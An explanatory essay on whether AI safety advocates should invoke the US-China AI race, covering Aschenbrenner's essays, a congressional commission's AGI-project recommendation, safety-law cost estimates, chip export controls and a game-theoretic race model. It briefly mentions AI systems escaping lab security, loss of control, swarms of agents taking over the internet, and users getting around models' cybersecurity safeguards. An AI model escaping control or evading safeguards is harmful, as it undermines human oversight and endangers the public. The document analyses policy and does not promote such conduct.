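# Should AI Safety Advocates Invoke the US-China Race?

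## What "Situational Awareness" and the US-China commission argued

The United States and China are the two leading developers of artificial intelligence, and American politicians of both parties often describe AI as a race between them. AI safety advocates, who seek policies to reduce the risk of catastrophe from advanced AI, disagree about whether to do the same. Some present safety measures as a way to protect an American advantage. Others think that race framing, which presents AI policy as a contest with China that the United States must win, makes catastrophe more likely.

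The dispute is about AI systems that do not yet exist. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people at nearly all cognitive tasks, and superintelligence is AI far more capable than people at nearly all of them. A country's lead is how far its AI is ahead of another's, usually measured in months. A decisive strategic advantage is a technological lead large enough to let its holder dominate all rivals.

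People who say America must stay ahead of China may mean any of three things. They may mean that a lead makes safety easier, because a developer who is well ahead can slow down without being overtaken. They may mean that safety rules would not make the United States lose its lead, so Congress can pass them without worrying about Beijing. Or they may mean that the United States must avoid safety rules to win, which is what opponents of regulation usually have in mind. Evidence for one of these claims is not evidence for the others, and the last two contradict each other.

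### Aschenbrenner's case for a lead

The best-known argument that a lead makes safety easier comes from Leopold Aschenbrenner, who previously worked at OpenAI on the team studying how to control AI smarter than people. He released *Situational Awareness*, a book-length series of essays, on 4 June 2024 (Kannegieter, *AI Timelines and National Security*, 2024). OpenAI had fired him that April, and he later founded an AGI investment fund, according to The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*.

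Aschenbrenner's chapter on China starts with military power. He expects AI to take over AI research, with each generation of systems building the next. In this process, known as an intelligence explosion, AI would go from roughly human level to far beyond it within months or a few years. Billions of automated scientists could then work on weapons and compress a century of military progress into less than a decade.

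Aschenbrenner used the 1991 Gulf War to show how much a technological lead matters in battle. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, in prepared defences, and the American-led coalition barely matched it in numbers. But the coalition had guided munitions, early stealth aircraft and better sensors, a lead he put at 20 to 30 years. The ground war lasted 100 hours. By his figures, 292 coalition soldiers and 20,000 to 50,000 Iraqis died, and the coalition lost 31 tanks while destroying more than 3,000. He thought a lead of one to three years on superintelligence could be just as decisive, enough even to find and disable a rival's nuclear forces before they could fire. He added that a lead of a few months might be enough if the intelligence explosion was fast.

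The Gulf War supports only part of this argument. It shows that a force with much newer weapons can rout a larger one, but the coalition had spent decades building those weapons and training with them. Aschenbrenner granted that scientific limits and practical frictions might slow progress, but replied that a decisive advantage would not require godlike advances and that a billion superintelligent scientists could do a great deal. His claim that a year's lead in AI would become a generation's lead in weapons therefore depends entirely on his forecast of the intelligence explosion.

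He rated Chinese models in mid-2024 as no better than those of second-tier American labs, so he also had to show that America could lose its lead. He saw two ways for China to catch up.

"Situational Awareness" argued that China could outbuild the United States. Chinese firms could already make chips that the essay judged only two to three times worse for the money than Nvidia's. It expected electricity to become a tighter limit than chips, and China had added about as much generating capacity in a decade as the whole American grid has.

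"Situational Awareness" also argued that American laboratories' security was so poor that Chinese spies could steal their algorithms, or the finished model itself. It predicted that the laboratories' lead in algorithms would be worth as much as a computing cluster 10 or even 100 times larger. It described what would follow "if and when" the Chinese Communist Party recognized the importance of AGI, and advised planning on the assumption that the Party would, but it did not say that China was already racing.

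Safety enters the argument only at this point. Aschenbrenner thought the leading developer might have to stop for perhaps six months during the intelligence explosion to make sure its systems were still under control, or divert a large share of its computing power to safety research. He called this cashing in part of the lead. A developer with a two-year lead could pause for six months and still be 18 months ahead, but one with a two-month lead would fall four months behind, so it would almost certainly press on. Once the US had clearly won, Washington could offer China non-interference and a share of the benefits in return for accepting limits on the technology. He dismissed a safety treaty before that point as "fanciful".

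The arithmetic is sound, but it shows only that a leader *could* pause. A leader might not choose to, because the fear of China that justifies getting ahead is also a reason never to give up any of the lead. Aschenbrenner recognized part of this difficulty in a later chapter, *IV. The Project*, where he pointed out that American companies race one another as well as China, and could use the lead to pause only if they coordinated.

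His answer was a government AGI project, which he expected by 2027 or 2028. The leading laboratories would merge more or less voluntarily, perhaps under something like a defence contract, Congress would appropriate trillions of dollars, and a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. He imagined officials considering a three-month delay after ambiguous safety tests, just as they received intelligence that China had stolen the model and was racing ahead. He did not say what they should do, and admitted he was not confident that a government project would handle such choices competently.

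Safety rules play little part in this plan. Aschenbrenner wrote that regulation might suit slow progress, but that an intelligence explosion would be more like fighting a war. Advocates who cite him in support of legislation therefore add their own premise, that ordinary rules would leave the US lead intact. He also described his main claim about the project as a prediction, not a recommendation, though in the same chapter he called the project the only sane option and favored starting it early. Critics accuse him of helping to create the race he predicted.

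### The commission's recommendation

Five months later the idea appeared in the *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) of the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), a bipartisan body that Congress created in 2000 to advise it on how trade with China affects national security. The report's first recommendation was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" dedicated to "racing to and acquiring" AGI. All 12 commissioners voted for the report, and they counted this among the ten most important of its 32 recommendations.

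The commission proposed two measures. Congress would give the executive branch authority to sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies, along with the money to fund them. The secretary of defense would give AI supplies a "DX" rating, the top priority in the system for ranking orders that American manufacturers must fill. Neither measure deals with safety, and the recommendation makes no provision for slowing down.

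The report's reasons mostly concern competition in general. It describes the two countries as "neck and neck" across critical technologies, with the leader varying by technology, according to The Decoder's *US Congress pushes for Manhattan Project-style AGI program to outpace China*. China had given AI a central place in its military plans and published more AI research than the United States. The commissioners also described heavy Chinese subsidies for AI, batteries, robotics and chips. These are reasons to worry about China's industry and military, but they do not show that Beijing was trying to build AGI.

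Commissioner Michael Kuiken, who had put the idea to his colleagues, made the case more directly in an interview with Axios early in 2025. He said that everyone in the field was heading towards AGI and that the United States had to be the first mover. When the interviewer asked about the danger of people losing control of such a system, he said he would rather the American government had it than the Chinese, and that there were risks along the way which "we're gonna have to confront". He did not address whether any owner could control it. Aschenbrenner wanted a lead partly so that the leader could stop and check, whereas Kuiken treated being first as the whole aim. Kuiken's colleague Randall Schriver did not rule out regulation, but said he worried more about complacency while China surged ahead.

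Aschenbrenner's influence on the commissioners is uncertain. According to *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), people in Silicon Valley had discussed a Manhattan Project for superintelligence for years before his essay brought the idea into the mainstream. The timing is consistent with his having influenced the commission, but it does not show where Kuiken got the idea.

### Was China racing?

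Garrison Lovely, a freelance journalist who writes about AI, checked the report's evidence on the day the report came out. Jacob Helberg, a commissioner and an adviser to the chief executive of the software company Palantir, had told Reuters that China was "racing towards AGI". Lovely found nothing in the report to support that claim. Its 793 pages mentioned AGI only a handful of times, always in passages recommending that the United States race to build it.

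Lovely noted that China's 2017 national plan set the goal of leading the world in AI by 2030, but its targets were for an industry worth about a trillion yuan. That figure was close to ordinary market forecasts and far from the upheaval that AGI implies. Lovely also found technical errors in the commission's report, including references to a nonexistent "ChatGPT-3" and a definition of AGI that requires a system both to be "as good as" people and to surpass the smartest people at every task. Lovely compared the episode to the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when American politicians warned of a Soviet advantage in missiles that turned out not to exist.

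Lovely did not claim to have shown that China was not racing. One reader replied that a 2017 document reveals little about what Chinese leaders privately wanted in 2024, and that the technical slips did not affect whether AGI mattered. Lovely answered that if a commission devoted to China could not produce evidence of a race, that was itself informative. This inference is weakened by the fact that the USCC receives classified briefings and puts some of what it learns in a classified annex, which Lovely could not check. The criticism of the public case still stands, since Congress and the press had only Helberg's word that China was racing.

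Kuiken told Axios that the United States should assume China might surprise it at any time, and should not wait for its intelligence agencies to report that the country had fallen behind. His defence therefore did not depend on evidence of a Chinese programme. This is a coherent policy towards a secretive rival, but it gives no indication of when to stop, because a lack of evidence can never count against it and a Chinese planner could reason the same way about Washington.

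Later accounts of China's strategy are closer to Lovely's reading than to Helberg's. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* says Chinese developers are racing for other kinds of progress, partly because of limits on their industry and partly because of Beijing's priorities. The USCC's own staff took a similar view in *Two Loops* (2026). They described a strategy of releasing open models and gathering data from factories that use them, and warned that it could give China an advantage even if American controls kept it short of advanced chips. These accounts don't prove what Chinese leaders intended in 2024, but they describe a different contest from the one in the commission's top recommendation.

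### What became of the project

When Kuiken and Schriver spoke to Axios, the commissioners were still circulating the report in Washington and Congress was busy with a budget bill. The USCC's *Comprehensive List of the Commission's 2025 Recommendations* (2025) contains no AGI project and no sign that Congress had set one up. Breaking Defense's *Congress should establish, fund new quantum tech initiative to beat China* (2025) led with the commission's new national goal, "Quantum First" by 2030. On AI, the commissioners wanted tracking technology in advanced chips and a rule limiting Chinese customers to renting the most powerful ones through the cloud. One recommendation on technology competition with China is classified and may include the AGI project. The commissioners used the same reasoning in the quantum proposal, where they *presumed* that China was racing to build code-breaking quantum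 computers and probably hiding its best work.

By the time of the USCC's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026), the two men who had publicly defended the AGI project, Schriver and Kuiken, were the commission's chair and vice chair. The report did not revive the proposal, judging from Radio Free Asia's *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026). The AI proposals that article describes are for independent security reviews of Chinese open-weight models (models that anyone can download and run) in sensitive uses, and for proof that chip exports to China would not leave American buyers short. In August 2026, Kuiken called a national data strategy the commission's most important recommendation, according to 观察者网's *刚访华不久，美国会机构就嚷嚷：中国占尽优势，咱也得搞* (2026), a Chinese news report based on Reuters.

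Congress continued to describe AI as a race with China but did not take up the project. At a hearing in June 2026, members of both parties supported keeping America's lead in AI (Quaggin, *US lawmakers warn next revolution in AI race must be in America*, 2026). That November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) published a joint report on cheap Chinese models already widely used across the American economy. It recommended building an American alternative and punishing the illicit copying of American models. By then, fears about China had shifted to market share, data and chips.

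### Who was responsible?

The recommendation caused dismay in November 2024 on the EA Forum, the online discussion board of effective altruism. Many people working on AI safety come from this movement. One participant wrote that they had cried all day. They thought the movement had contributed to the result, because Aschenbrenner came out of its circles and got part of his influence and thinking from them. Another participant agreed about his origins but not about the blame. They argued that there would have been no atomic bomb without the physicists of the 1930s, yet nobody holds every physicist who taught a bomb-maker responsible for it.

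A harsher criticism, aimed at safety advocates rather than Aschenbrenner, was that they had spent years telling the world that superintelligence was close and immensely powerful, and that some listeners would predictably ignore the warning and decide to build it first. One advocate replied by asking whether the alternative was to lie. Many in the movement had kept quiet about AI's potential to avoid this, but the commission reached its recommendation anyway.

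Participants also disagreed about how common "beat China" arguments had been within the movement. One had heard that many of its policy specialists privately agreed with Aschenbrenner about China, but thought there was only a 50% chance that the rumour was true. Another recalled that early research from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Washington think tank with ties to the movement, had countered exaggerated claims about Chinese AI. The center's support for US controls on exporting advanced chips and chip-making equipment to China was harder to classify. A participant who checked the witness list for the commission's hearings found two people from the center and, on a quick reading, no clear call for an arms race from either.

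There was better evidence that opinion had shifted over time. One participant remembered "beat China" as the mainstream view in the movement just before ChatGPT's release in late 2022, and pointed to an essay from that August by the widely read blogger Scott Alexander. Alexander had called China the biggest obstacle to slowing AI down, and asked whether readers would prefer superintelligence from OpenAI in 2040, from Facebook in 2044 or from China in 2048. But he had also conceded that an agreement with China might be easier than making superintelligence safe, a reason not to race that a hurried official could easily have missed. Another participant thought that work in Washington had hardened people's views, because anyone there who said both that AI would be enormously powerful and that there was no hurry to beat China suffered for it.

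A disagreement about which outcome to fear more underlay the question of blame. One participant held that pushing for an arms race was wrong even if there were only a 5% chance that advanced AI would prove hard to control. A second replied that this would not persuade people who put the chance of a Chinese victory above 5% and thought a world shaped by AI loyal to Beijing would be about as bad as one in which people had lost control of AI. The second participant found that view unreasonable, since the Chinese government presumably also wants people to exist and live reasonably well, but said it was fairly common among effective altruists who worked on AI policy.

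## Whether invoking China helps pass safety measures

The practical case for race framing is that American officials already think about AI in terms of China, and are more likely to listen to advocates who do the same. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes two senators at a hearing in May 2025. The Republican Ted Cruz said America had to beat China in the AI race, and the Democrat Maria Cantwell said "we want to win against China". In his farewell address that January, President Biden warned that AI could create new threats without safeguards and insisted that America, not China, must lead its development. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* quotes Samm Sacks of the think tank New America, who is critical of the habit of invoking China, on an open secret in Washington: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done".

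Advocates can also make this argument honestly, because some safety measures serve national security. Limits on chip exports slow a rival's AI development. Better security at American laboratories makes them harder for Chinese spies to infiltrate and for a dangerous AI system to escape.

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, is the best-known person in the industry to combine the two causes. He wants stricter limits on chip exports to China because he fears it would overtake the United States in wealth and military strength if it built powerful AI first. According to Transformer's summary, his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* proposed an "entente" of democracies that would develop AI quickly while keeping key chips from their rivals. Authoritarian countries could share in the economic benefits if they became liberal democracies, but would otherwise face the alliance's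 superior, AI-enhanced military.

None of this limits American developers. An advocate who also wants safety testing in the United States has to answer the objection that testing would make the country lose its lead.

### Alexander's arithmetic

Scott Alexander answered that objection with numbers in Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*. He started from an estimate that the United States has about ten times as much computing power for AI as China, which he equated to a lead of one to two years. He argued that computing power mostly determines how good a model is, because each country soon copies or steals the other's better methods.

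He then estimated the cost of complying with the rules. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act mainly ask the largest developers to publish safety policies, protect whistleblowers, test whether their models could help cause mass casualties, and report alarming results to the government. He estimated that METR and Apollo Research, two nonprofits that run similar tests, spend about $5 million and $15 million a year. He assumed a large company would spend $25 million on testing and expected OpenAI's GPT-6 to cost $25 billion to $75 billion to train, so testing would add at most 0.1% to the cost. People who had worked at AI laboratories told him that staffing, complexity and delay would bring the figure closer to 1%. He added another 1% for the demands he expected next, which were outside safety audits and technology to verify where chips are.

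If training costs 2% more, the same budget buys a model about 9.8 times as large as China's best (10 ÷ 1.02), instead of 10 times as large.

Alexander compared this with the effect of chip exports, using projections from the Institute for Progress, a think tank. Without smuggling, the United States would add 31 times as much computing power as China in 2026. Smuggling at the usual rate would cut that ratio to 10, and the chip sales then under discussion would cut it to about 1.7. He concluded that anyone worried about the race should worry far more about chip exports than about safety laws.

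Later figures support his starting point. The Hudson Institute cites estimates that in 2026 the United States would produce the equivalent of 6.89 million of Nvidia's B300 chips, and the Chinese company Huawei between 62,000 and 160,000. The ratio is at least 43 to 1, but it leaves out the foreign chips that Chinese companies buy, smuggle or rent. The estimates come from the Institute for Progress, so they are not an independent check.

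The cost estimate is less certain because it rests on a few conversations and a guess about future demands. Alexander accepted that he might be wrong by a factor of ten, and that ten such rules together could decide a close race. Ten rules that each raised costs by 10% would multiply them by about 2.6 and shrink a tenfold advantage to less than fourfold.

His method also measures the burden in money, whereas a slowdown uses up time. If a tenfold difference in computing power amounts to a lead of one to two years, a 2% rise in costs shortens the lead by only three to six days. A 30-day wait before release could shorten it by five to ten times as much, though the real loss would be smaller if the company kept training its next model in the meantime. The six-month halt that Aschenbrenner imagined would use up a quarter to a half of the lead. Alexander's arithmetic therefore applies to disclosure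 and testing laws but not to a slowdown by the United States alone. He answered that most people who want a pause want a mutual one, under a treaty that China also signs. He conceded that stronger rules might one day slow American AI substantially, and that this would matter more once China solved its chip shortage, probably in the 2030s.

He also thought China was more likely to win by using AI in factories, weapons and public services than by building better models. Rules on AI users could affect that competition, and he gave the example of a 2024 Colorado law that requires yearly assessments from institutions that use AI to make decisions about people. Safety laws like SB 53, however, apply to a handful of developers and barely affect other businesses. He suggested they might even help the United States, because SB 53 makes developers report how they protect their models from theft.

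### The 2022 export controls

People worried about catastrophic risk from AI were closely involved when the Biden administration restricted China's access to advanced chips and chip-making equipment in October 2022. According to Transformer's summary of WIRED's findings, key work on the controls traced back to several people who had overlapped at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology and the White House science office. One was Jason Matheny, who had studied existential risk at Oxford and worked for a national commission on AI. In 2021, that commission warned that the United States was unprepared for Chinese competition and called for tighter controls on chip-making equipment. Two others, Tarun Chhabra and Ben Buchanan, became technology advisers in the White House. Open Philanthropy, a foundation focused on global catastrophic risks, helped fund the center and is Transformer's main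 funder.

The export controls are the best precedent for the persuasion argument, since people with safety concerns gained real influence by working on national security. But the controls were about China from the start, so their success is weak evidence that invoking China can help pass a policy about something else, such as testing American models.

### How opponents used the same argument

*When the Chips Are Down* (2026), by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh with Liu, Snell and Hashim, describes how technology companies have invoked the race with China to seek contracts and lighter regulation. Liu drew on it for the Transformer article. In 2017, Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that his company needed billions in government money. One official later concluded this was a sales pitch. In 2018, Mark Zuckerberg warned senators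 investigating Facebook that restricting facial recognition would let Chinese companies get ahead. OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its submission on President Trump's AI plan, using it to support every proposal, including looser copyright rules.

The history shows that the argument is common and that the companies making it often stood to gain. That history is weaker evidence that the argument changed any decision, because those companies also had money and access to officials.

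California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill, would have required companies to test powerful models for safety before release. A website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, but his main stated objection was that it singled out the largest models regardless of how people used them.

In 2025, supporters of a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws invoked competition with China to try to get it through Congress. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) quotes a trade-group leader who called the moratorium "important in the race against China", and advertisements warning that China must not get the upper hand. The Senate removed the moratorium by 99 votes to 1, so invoking China was not enough to save an unpopular measure, even with industry money behind it.

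Opponents of regulation have also pointed to China's rules as a reason not to regulate. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), a study of Senate hearings in 2023 and 2024, quotes the head of an AI company who urged senators not to copy the rules China had adopted. Advocates who describe China as a threat may make comparisons to Chinese regulation more damaging to their own proposals.

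Trump administration officials have explicitly cited the race as a reason to accept risk. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, ordering the military to adopt AI quickly, wrote that the "risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", meaning AI that does not reliably do what people intend. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, used the race to defend a decision already made. He said that the Chinese company DeepSeek's R1 model proved Trump right to revoke Biden's order on AI safety, which Trump had done the day R1 came out.

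### Chip sales to China

Both sides of the dispute over chip sales say they want America to win. Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, calls export controls "misguided" and says America wins by sharing its technology with the world. Sacks argued that it was better for Chinese AI systems to run on American chips than for China to have good reason to make its own. Anthropic wants tighter controls. Astral Codex Ten pointed out that some people who oppose safety rules for fear of losing to China also favor selling it chips, which would reduce America's lead far more than the rules would.

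In early December 2026, the administration was still allowing sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China case by case, according to Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*. Nvidia itself had stopped selling them. Congress was preparing to attach three bills to the annual defence bill, which it has passed every year for more than half a century:

- The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of chips as powerful as Nvidia's newer Blackwell line for at least 18 months. It would also restrict Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips abroad, and give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips.
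- The Chip Security Act would require companies to track the location or inventory of advanced chips shipped abroad.
- The MATCH Act would restrict sales and servicing of Dutch and Japanese chip-making equipment, after giving allied governments 150 days to bring in matching controls.

On 3 December, Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed to attach the bills, which were not yet law.

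Talk of China cannot by itself explain this progress, because it was just as common in 2025, when Nvidia and the White House got a similar measure removed from the defence bill. One change was a scandal in November 2026, when newspapers reported that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had had a relationship with a businesswoman whom American authorities suspect of spying for China, which Beijing denies. She had worked for a company suspected of helping China get restricted chips. House Speaker Mike Johnson soon spoke of a "developing consensus" on limiting exports (The Korea Times, 2026, *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction*). At the December hearing, Huang conceded that computers containing Nvidia chips were being smuggled into China (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). But the bills had momentum before the scandal,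 as a move to put three chip measures into the defence bill was under way in July (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

The Chip Security Act may be the best evidence for the persuasion argument. Alexander had listed location checks on chips among safety advocates' next demands, because governments could use them to monitor an international pause. Senators were close to requiring something similar for a different reason. Both Scott and the committee's senior Democrat, Elizabeth Warren, spoke of national security in their opening remarks on 3 December, according to *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026). A tracking system designed to catch smugglers would be a start toward verifying a pause, though it might not be good enough to do so.

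### The executive orders of May and June 2026

Trump invoked China against a safety measure in May 2026. Anthropic had recently introduced Mythos, a model with unprecedented hacking abilities, and officials had drafted an order under which companies could voluntarily give national security agencies their most advanced models up to 90 days before release. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI supported the order. The White House called off the signing about three hours before the ceremony. According to Lawfare, Trump told reporters that the United States was leading China and that he did not want to get in the way of that lead.

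Other accounts put less weight on China. In Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026), a source said the delay was mainly because Trump "just hates regulation". Semafor reported that Zuckerberg, Sacks and Elon Musk had persuaded the White House to drop the order, though Musk publicly denied pressing for this. Trump publicly gave China as the reason, but the outcome might have been the same without that concern.

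The delay was also short. On 2 June, the White House released a version that kept participation voluntary but asked for up to 30 days of assessment instead of 90. Even if development stopped completely during the review, 90 days would be at most a quarter of the lead Alexander estimates, and 30 days at most a twelfth. It is unclear whether China was a reason for the shorter period.

That same month, the government stopped Anthropic from offering its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models for a couple of weeks because officials feared that users could get around the models' cybersecurity safeguards. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) reports that officials relied on export control law because the country had no safety law written for AI. This restricted an American developer much more than either order did. The stated worry was hacking, which suggests that advocates can appeal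 to national security without invoking a race.

### Amodei's call for a slowdown

On 12 September 2026, Amodei warned that within six to 12 months AI might be able to coordinate swarms of autonomous agents powerful enough to take over the internet. He asked the leading companies to accept outside scrutiny and slow down together. He also wanted democratic governments to coordinate safety standards and negotiate with "authoritarian powers" such as China. Altman and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed him, and Musk and Microsoft's Satya Nadella indicated that they agreed.

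Trump replied the next day that the United States was ahead of China and that he wanted to keep it that way, because "whoever wins AI wins". Speaker Johnson accepted the need for "some guardrails" but said that losing America's edge over China would threaten national security (ABC News, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*, 2026). Trump later portrayed the campaign for a slowdown as a conspiracy that helped China (Hsiao, *Trump calls AI slowdown a conspiracy that helps China*, 2026).

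Amodei was well placed to benefit from the persuasion argument, having spent years warning about Chinese AI and calling for tighter chip controls. Yet this record did not protect his proposal from the charge that it would help Beijing. It was a hard test of the argument, because he was asking for a slowdown, which Alexander's arithmetic does not support, and his plan depended on talks with China that had yet to produce anything. Trump also objected on other grounds. He asked why an industry's leaders would want rules that could bankrupt them, and he called the danger a hoax, a view that leaves little reason to slow down whatever China does.

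### Leadership without a race

Law professors Arbel and Tokson argue that advocates should drop the word "race" but keep appealing to American leadership. They say AI competition has no finish line and technical knowledge spreads too quickly for a lead to last. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, and DeepSeek matched the approach four months later. They think a lead is worth having but does not justify abandoning the cost-benefit analysis that governments apply to medicines and cars. They want the United States to compete by offering the most capable, safest and most reliable AI.

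This message doesn't measure success by speed, but Arbel and Tokson offer no evidence that it would persuade officials. Cruz has already rejected a similar message, saying that the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation" rather than adopt European-style regulation.

None of the episodes since 2022 isolates the effect of the China argument, because lobbying, scandal and the president's own views also influenced the outcomes. A survey experiment could isolate it better by describing the same safety bill to randomly chosen groups, giving some a China argument and others a plain safety argument, and comparing support. Some participants should also hear the reply that the bill would let China win, since advocates can rarely invoke China unopposed. Even then, a message that persuaded voters might not persuade a senator or a president.

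## Whether talk of a race makes a race more likely

An argument that wins over a senator can still do harm if officials in Beijing hear it too. Critics of race framing call it a self-fulfilling prophecy: Americans who describe a race that China has not entered may persuade China to enter it. They expect this to happen in four steps:

1. American officials come to treat advanced AI as a matter of national survival, and speed it up.
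2. Chinese officials conclude that the United States is seeking a decisive strategic advantage over them.
3. China starts a matching effort.
4. With a determined rival close behind, each side takes fewer precautions.

American officials have already cited the race as a reason to accept risk, as Hegseth did when he ordered the military to adopt AI quickly. Theorists have modelled how rivalry reduces caution. But the claim that American talk will start a Chinese programme is mostly a prediction.

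### Securitisation

In political science, securitisation means presenting an issue as a threat to survival so that extraordinary measures seem justified. Someone with authority declares the threat, and this works only if the audience accepts it. Whether people treat an issue as a security threat does not depend only on how many people it kills. A coal plant near a border might kill ten people a year in the neighbouring country without anyone there calling for military action, but a missile that killed five would probably bring a military response.

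Nathan Sears studied ten dangers to humanity in a 2023 doctoral thesis, including nuclear weapons, biological weapons, the ozone hole and AI. He found that governments tended to fail to deal with these dangers when the great powers put national survival ahead of addressing a shared threat. In the 1940s, for instance, some scientists wanted international control of atomic energy, but the great powers came to fear losing an arms race more than they feared the bomb itself.

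In 2024, a critic in the effective altruism movement applied this finding to Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*. By the critic's count, it mentions national security 31 times and humanity six times. Only one of its seven uses of "existential" clearly refers to the danger AGI poses to humanity, and three refer to a race with China.

The counts show what Aschenbrenner emphasized, but not what effect that had. Sears's cases have a similar weakness, because governments that already distrust each other are more likely both to talk about national survival and to refuse restraint. The United States and the Soviet Union might have built their arsenals even if people had used different words.

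The critic also doubted that officials driven by such fear would later use their lead to pause, as Aschenbrenner hoped they would. The Manhattan Project is a discouraging precedent, because the United States began it for fear of a German bomb and continued it after the German effort had failed.

### What Beijing might conclude

A Chinese official who believed Aschenbrenner's claims about the military power of superintelligence would have a strong reason to build it too, steal it, or stop the Americans from finishing it. The same critic saw a dilemma: either China understands the stakes, and an American project could provoke an attack before it succeeds, or China does not, and the United States has no rival to race.

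China may not understand the military power of superintelligence until the United States is already well ahead, but every public warning about that power makes it more likely that China will understand it early.

In *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern asked what the United States would do after winning. Gwern thought America could easily win a race that nobody else had entered, but only by a year or two, because its success would show every other country that AGI was possible and give them something to copy. The winner's options in the meantime included sabotaging Chinese projects by hacking, seeking United Nations approval for air strikes, sharing AGI with Beijing to placate it, or doing nothing and enjoying a year of rapid growth. Gwern challenged supporters of a race to say which option they had in mind, and why they expected a government to go through with it instead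 of choosing something easier.

Aschenbrenner's answer was to offer China a share of the benefits in return for limits on the technology. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, object that this assumes China would let the United States reach superintelligence without attacking first. The United States would then have to intimidate China into accepting its terms, or disarm it without intolerable harm. They also doubt that the Trump administration would use a victory to set up a safety regime, since it has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would do what people intend.

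### The dangers of a real race

Rendall and colleagues describe three dangers. One is simply that the United States might lose.

A race could also lead to war. Governments might hand decisions about nuclear weapons to AI to save time in a crisis. They might also misjudge the balance of power, because AI capabilities are harder to count than missiles, or strike early for fear of falling behind. Rendall and colleagues also give reasons to doubt that war would follow. Neither country would lightly attack a nuclear power's data centres, and officials who think superintelligence is science fiction will not go to war over it. The second reason should trouble advocates, because convincing officials that superintelligence would be decisive also gives them a motive for war.

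The last danger is that people lose control of AI. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, explain how faster development could contribute to this. Researchers can use each generation of AI to study how to make the next one safe. If development goes twice as fast, each generation is at the frontier for half as long, so researchers can do less safety work with it before a more capable system replaces it.

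Fear of the rival can also make people accept more risk. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning from AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and technology executive Alexandr Wang. The three recalled the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and thought officials might accept a double-digit chance of losing control of AI rather than fall behind.

### A model of the race

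*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this trade-off mathematically. Each team has a capability and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, so precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score builds its AI first, and its safety level is the probability that the AI works as intended rather than causing a disaster.

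A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity, or how bad each side thinks it would be for the other to win. A team with an enmity of 0 does not care who wins, while one with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success would be as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams and each knows the other's capability. Call the leader's advantage in capability Δ and its safety level *s*. If the follower accepts defeat, the leader succeeds with probability *s*, so the outcome is worth *s*(1 − *e*) to the follower. To overtake, the follower must cut its own safety to just below *s* − Δ, which makes winning worth about *s* − Δ. The follower will therefore try to overtake if

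*s* − Δ > *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* > Δ/*e*.

The leader wants as much safety as it can have without losing, so it chooses a safety level of Δ/*e*, its lead divided by the enmity, or 1 if the lead is larger than the enmity.

| Lead (Δ) | Enmity (*e*) | Leader's safety level | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.25 | 75% |
| 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 50% |

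With a lead of 0.2, an enmity of 0.4 and the leader's safety at 0.5, the follower's expected value is 0.3 whether it accepts defeat or overtakes. If enmity rises to 0.8 and the leader's safety stays the same, the expected value of accepting defeat falls to 0.1, while that of overtaking remains 0.3. The leader then has to halve its safety to 0.25 to stay in front. If the lead doubles to 0.4, the leader can return its safety to 0.5.

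In the model, a larger lead makes safety easier, as Aschenbrenner claims, and enmity makes it harder, as his critics claim. Whether an advocate's race framing improves safety depends on which effect is larger. If it increased the lead by half but doubled enmity, the leader's safety would fall by a quarter.

Armstrong and colleagues give both teams the same enmity, but the derivation uses only the follower's. If the United States is ahead, the result depends on how much Beijing fears an American victory. It would change if Chinese officials believed a threat, but not if speeches frightened only Americans.

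In the model, the lead is the gap between the top two teams, whatever country they are in, so a long American lead over China does not by itself make two evenly matched American companies safer.

The numbers are illustrations, not forecasts, and the model omits much of what the two sides disagree about. It treats the lead and enmity as fixed and independent, but the critics mainly claim that pursuing a lead creates enmity. It has a single round, in which teams cannot agree to slow down and precautions never make an AI more useful. Armstrong and colleagues also acknowledge that real teams might have uncertain information about their rivals and feel different levels of enmity towards them.

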